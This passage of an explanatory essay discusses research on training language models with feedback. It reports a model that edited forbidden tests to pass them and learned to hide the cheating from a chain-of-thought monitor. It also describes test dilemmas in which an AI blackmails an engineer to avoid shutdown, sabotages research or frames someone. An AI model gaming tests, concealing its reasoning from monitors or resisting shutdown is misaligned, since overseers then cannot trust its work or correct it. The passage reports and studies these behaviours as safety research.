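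Baker and colleagues tried a version of this with a less advanced model that had to repair programs. It could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. When rewarded only for passing the tests, the model cheated more and more often but said so in its reasoning, and a monitor that read only the reasoning eventually caught nearly every case. The researchers then withheld the reward whenever the monitor flagged cheating. Early in training, this led to more honest solutions and no more cheating. Later the model still cheated at a significant rate, though less than before, and the monitor caught almost none of it because the model wrote harmless-looking plans before editing the tests.

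This complicates the argument that feedback should address how a model reached its result. Feedback on a model's thoughts directly rewards it for hiding them, while feedback on its actions, such as editing a test, does not. Developers could therefore criticise only the log of actions, though Baker and colleagues warn that pressure on a model's outputs may also affect its reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

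The monitor in this experiment gave a verdict, not a written critique, and no experiment seems to have tested whether written critiques of reasoning have the same effect. Their effect might be stronger, because self-distillation adjusts the probability of every token. If the teacher has read a complaint about a bad plan, the student may learn exactly which words to avoid. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how such dense training signals affect monitoring.

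Companies have accidentally trained on models' visible reasoning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that graders saw the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in its ability to monitor those models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agrees that the evidence rules out a huge effect but argues that there could still be serious damage that OpenAI's methods would miss. Another Redwood post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, describes similar accidents at Anthropic and warns that the effects could carry over to later models trained on earlier models' reasoning.

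OpenAI found that current models often fail to follow instructions about what their chain of thought should look like, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that they would also struggle to disguise it. Their control over it improves somewhat with model size but declines with further training and longer thinking. However, Baker and colleagues' model did learn to hide its plans under direct pressure, so training may teach this control even to models that show little of it on request.

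### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Critiques usually explain why something is wrong, and a learner that learns the reason might apply it in situations the critic never saw. The best evidence on this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). This Anthropic study mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that sometimes behaved badly in three fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him. In the other two, it is tempted to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often the model took the harmful option, averaged over the three dilemmas.

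| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasons, in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The AI behaved well in the training examples for both the second and third rows. To get the examples with reasons, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open and to respect established rules, and removed them before training. ILF also adds critiques to the prompt and removes them before training.

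In the last row, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the training is quite different from the test. Claude wrote each reply, compared it with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the model still made harmful choices 19% of the time. Here general principles took the place of a critic, and the revised replies again became the training data.

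Training on similar dilemmas also generalised less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such dilemmas. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best on a broader automated check for misconduct. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

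These results support teaching reasons, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons. Rewriting a reply may improve its tone, detail and judgement as well as its explanation, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. The results also don't show that learning from words works better than learning from rewards. Choosing examples by a reward model's score gave a worse result than the 15% in the table, which the researchers attribute to that model's poor judgement of such cases. They got similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same dilemmas when the rewards were well chosen.

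The tests cover only a few kinds of misconduct, and most experiments used small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it, such as OpenAI's programming tasks.
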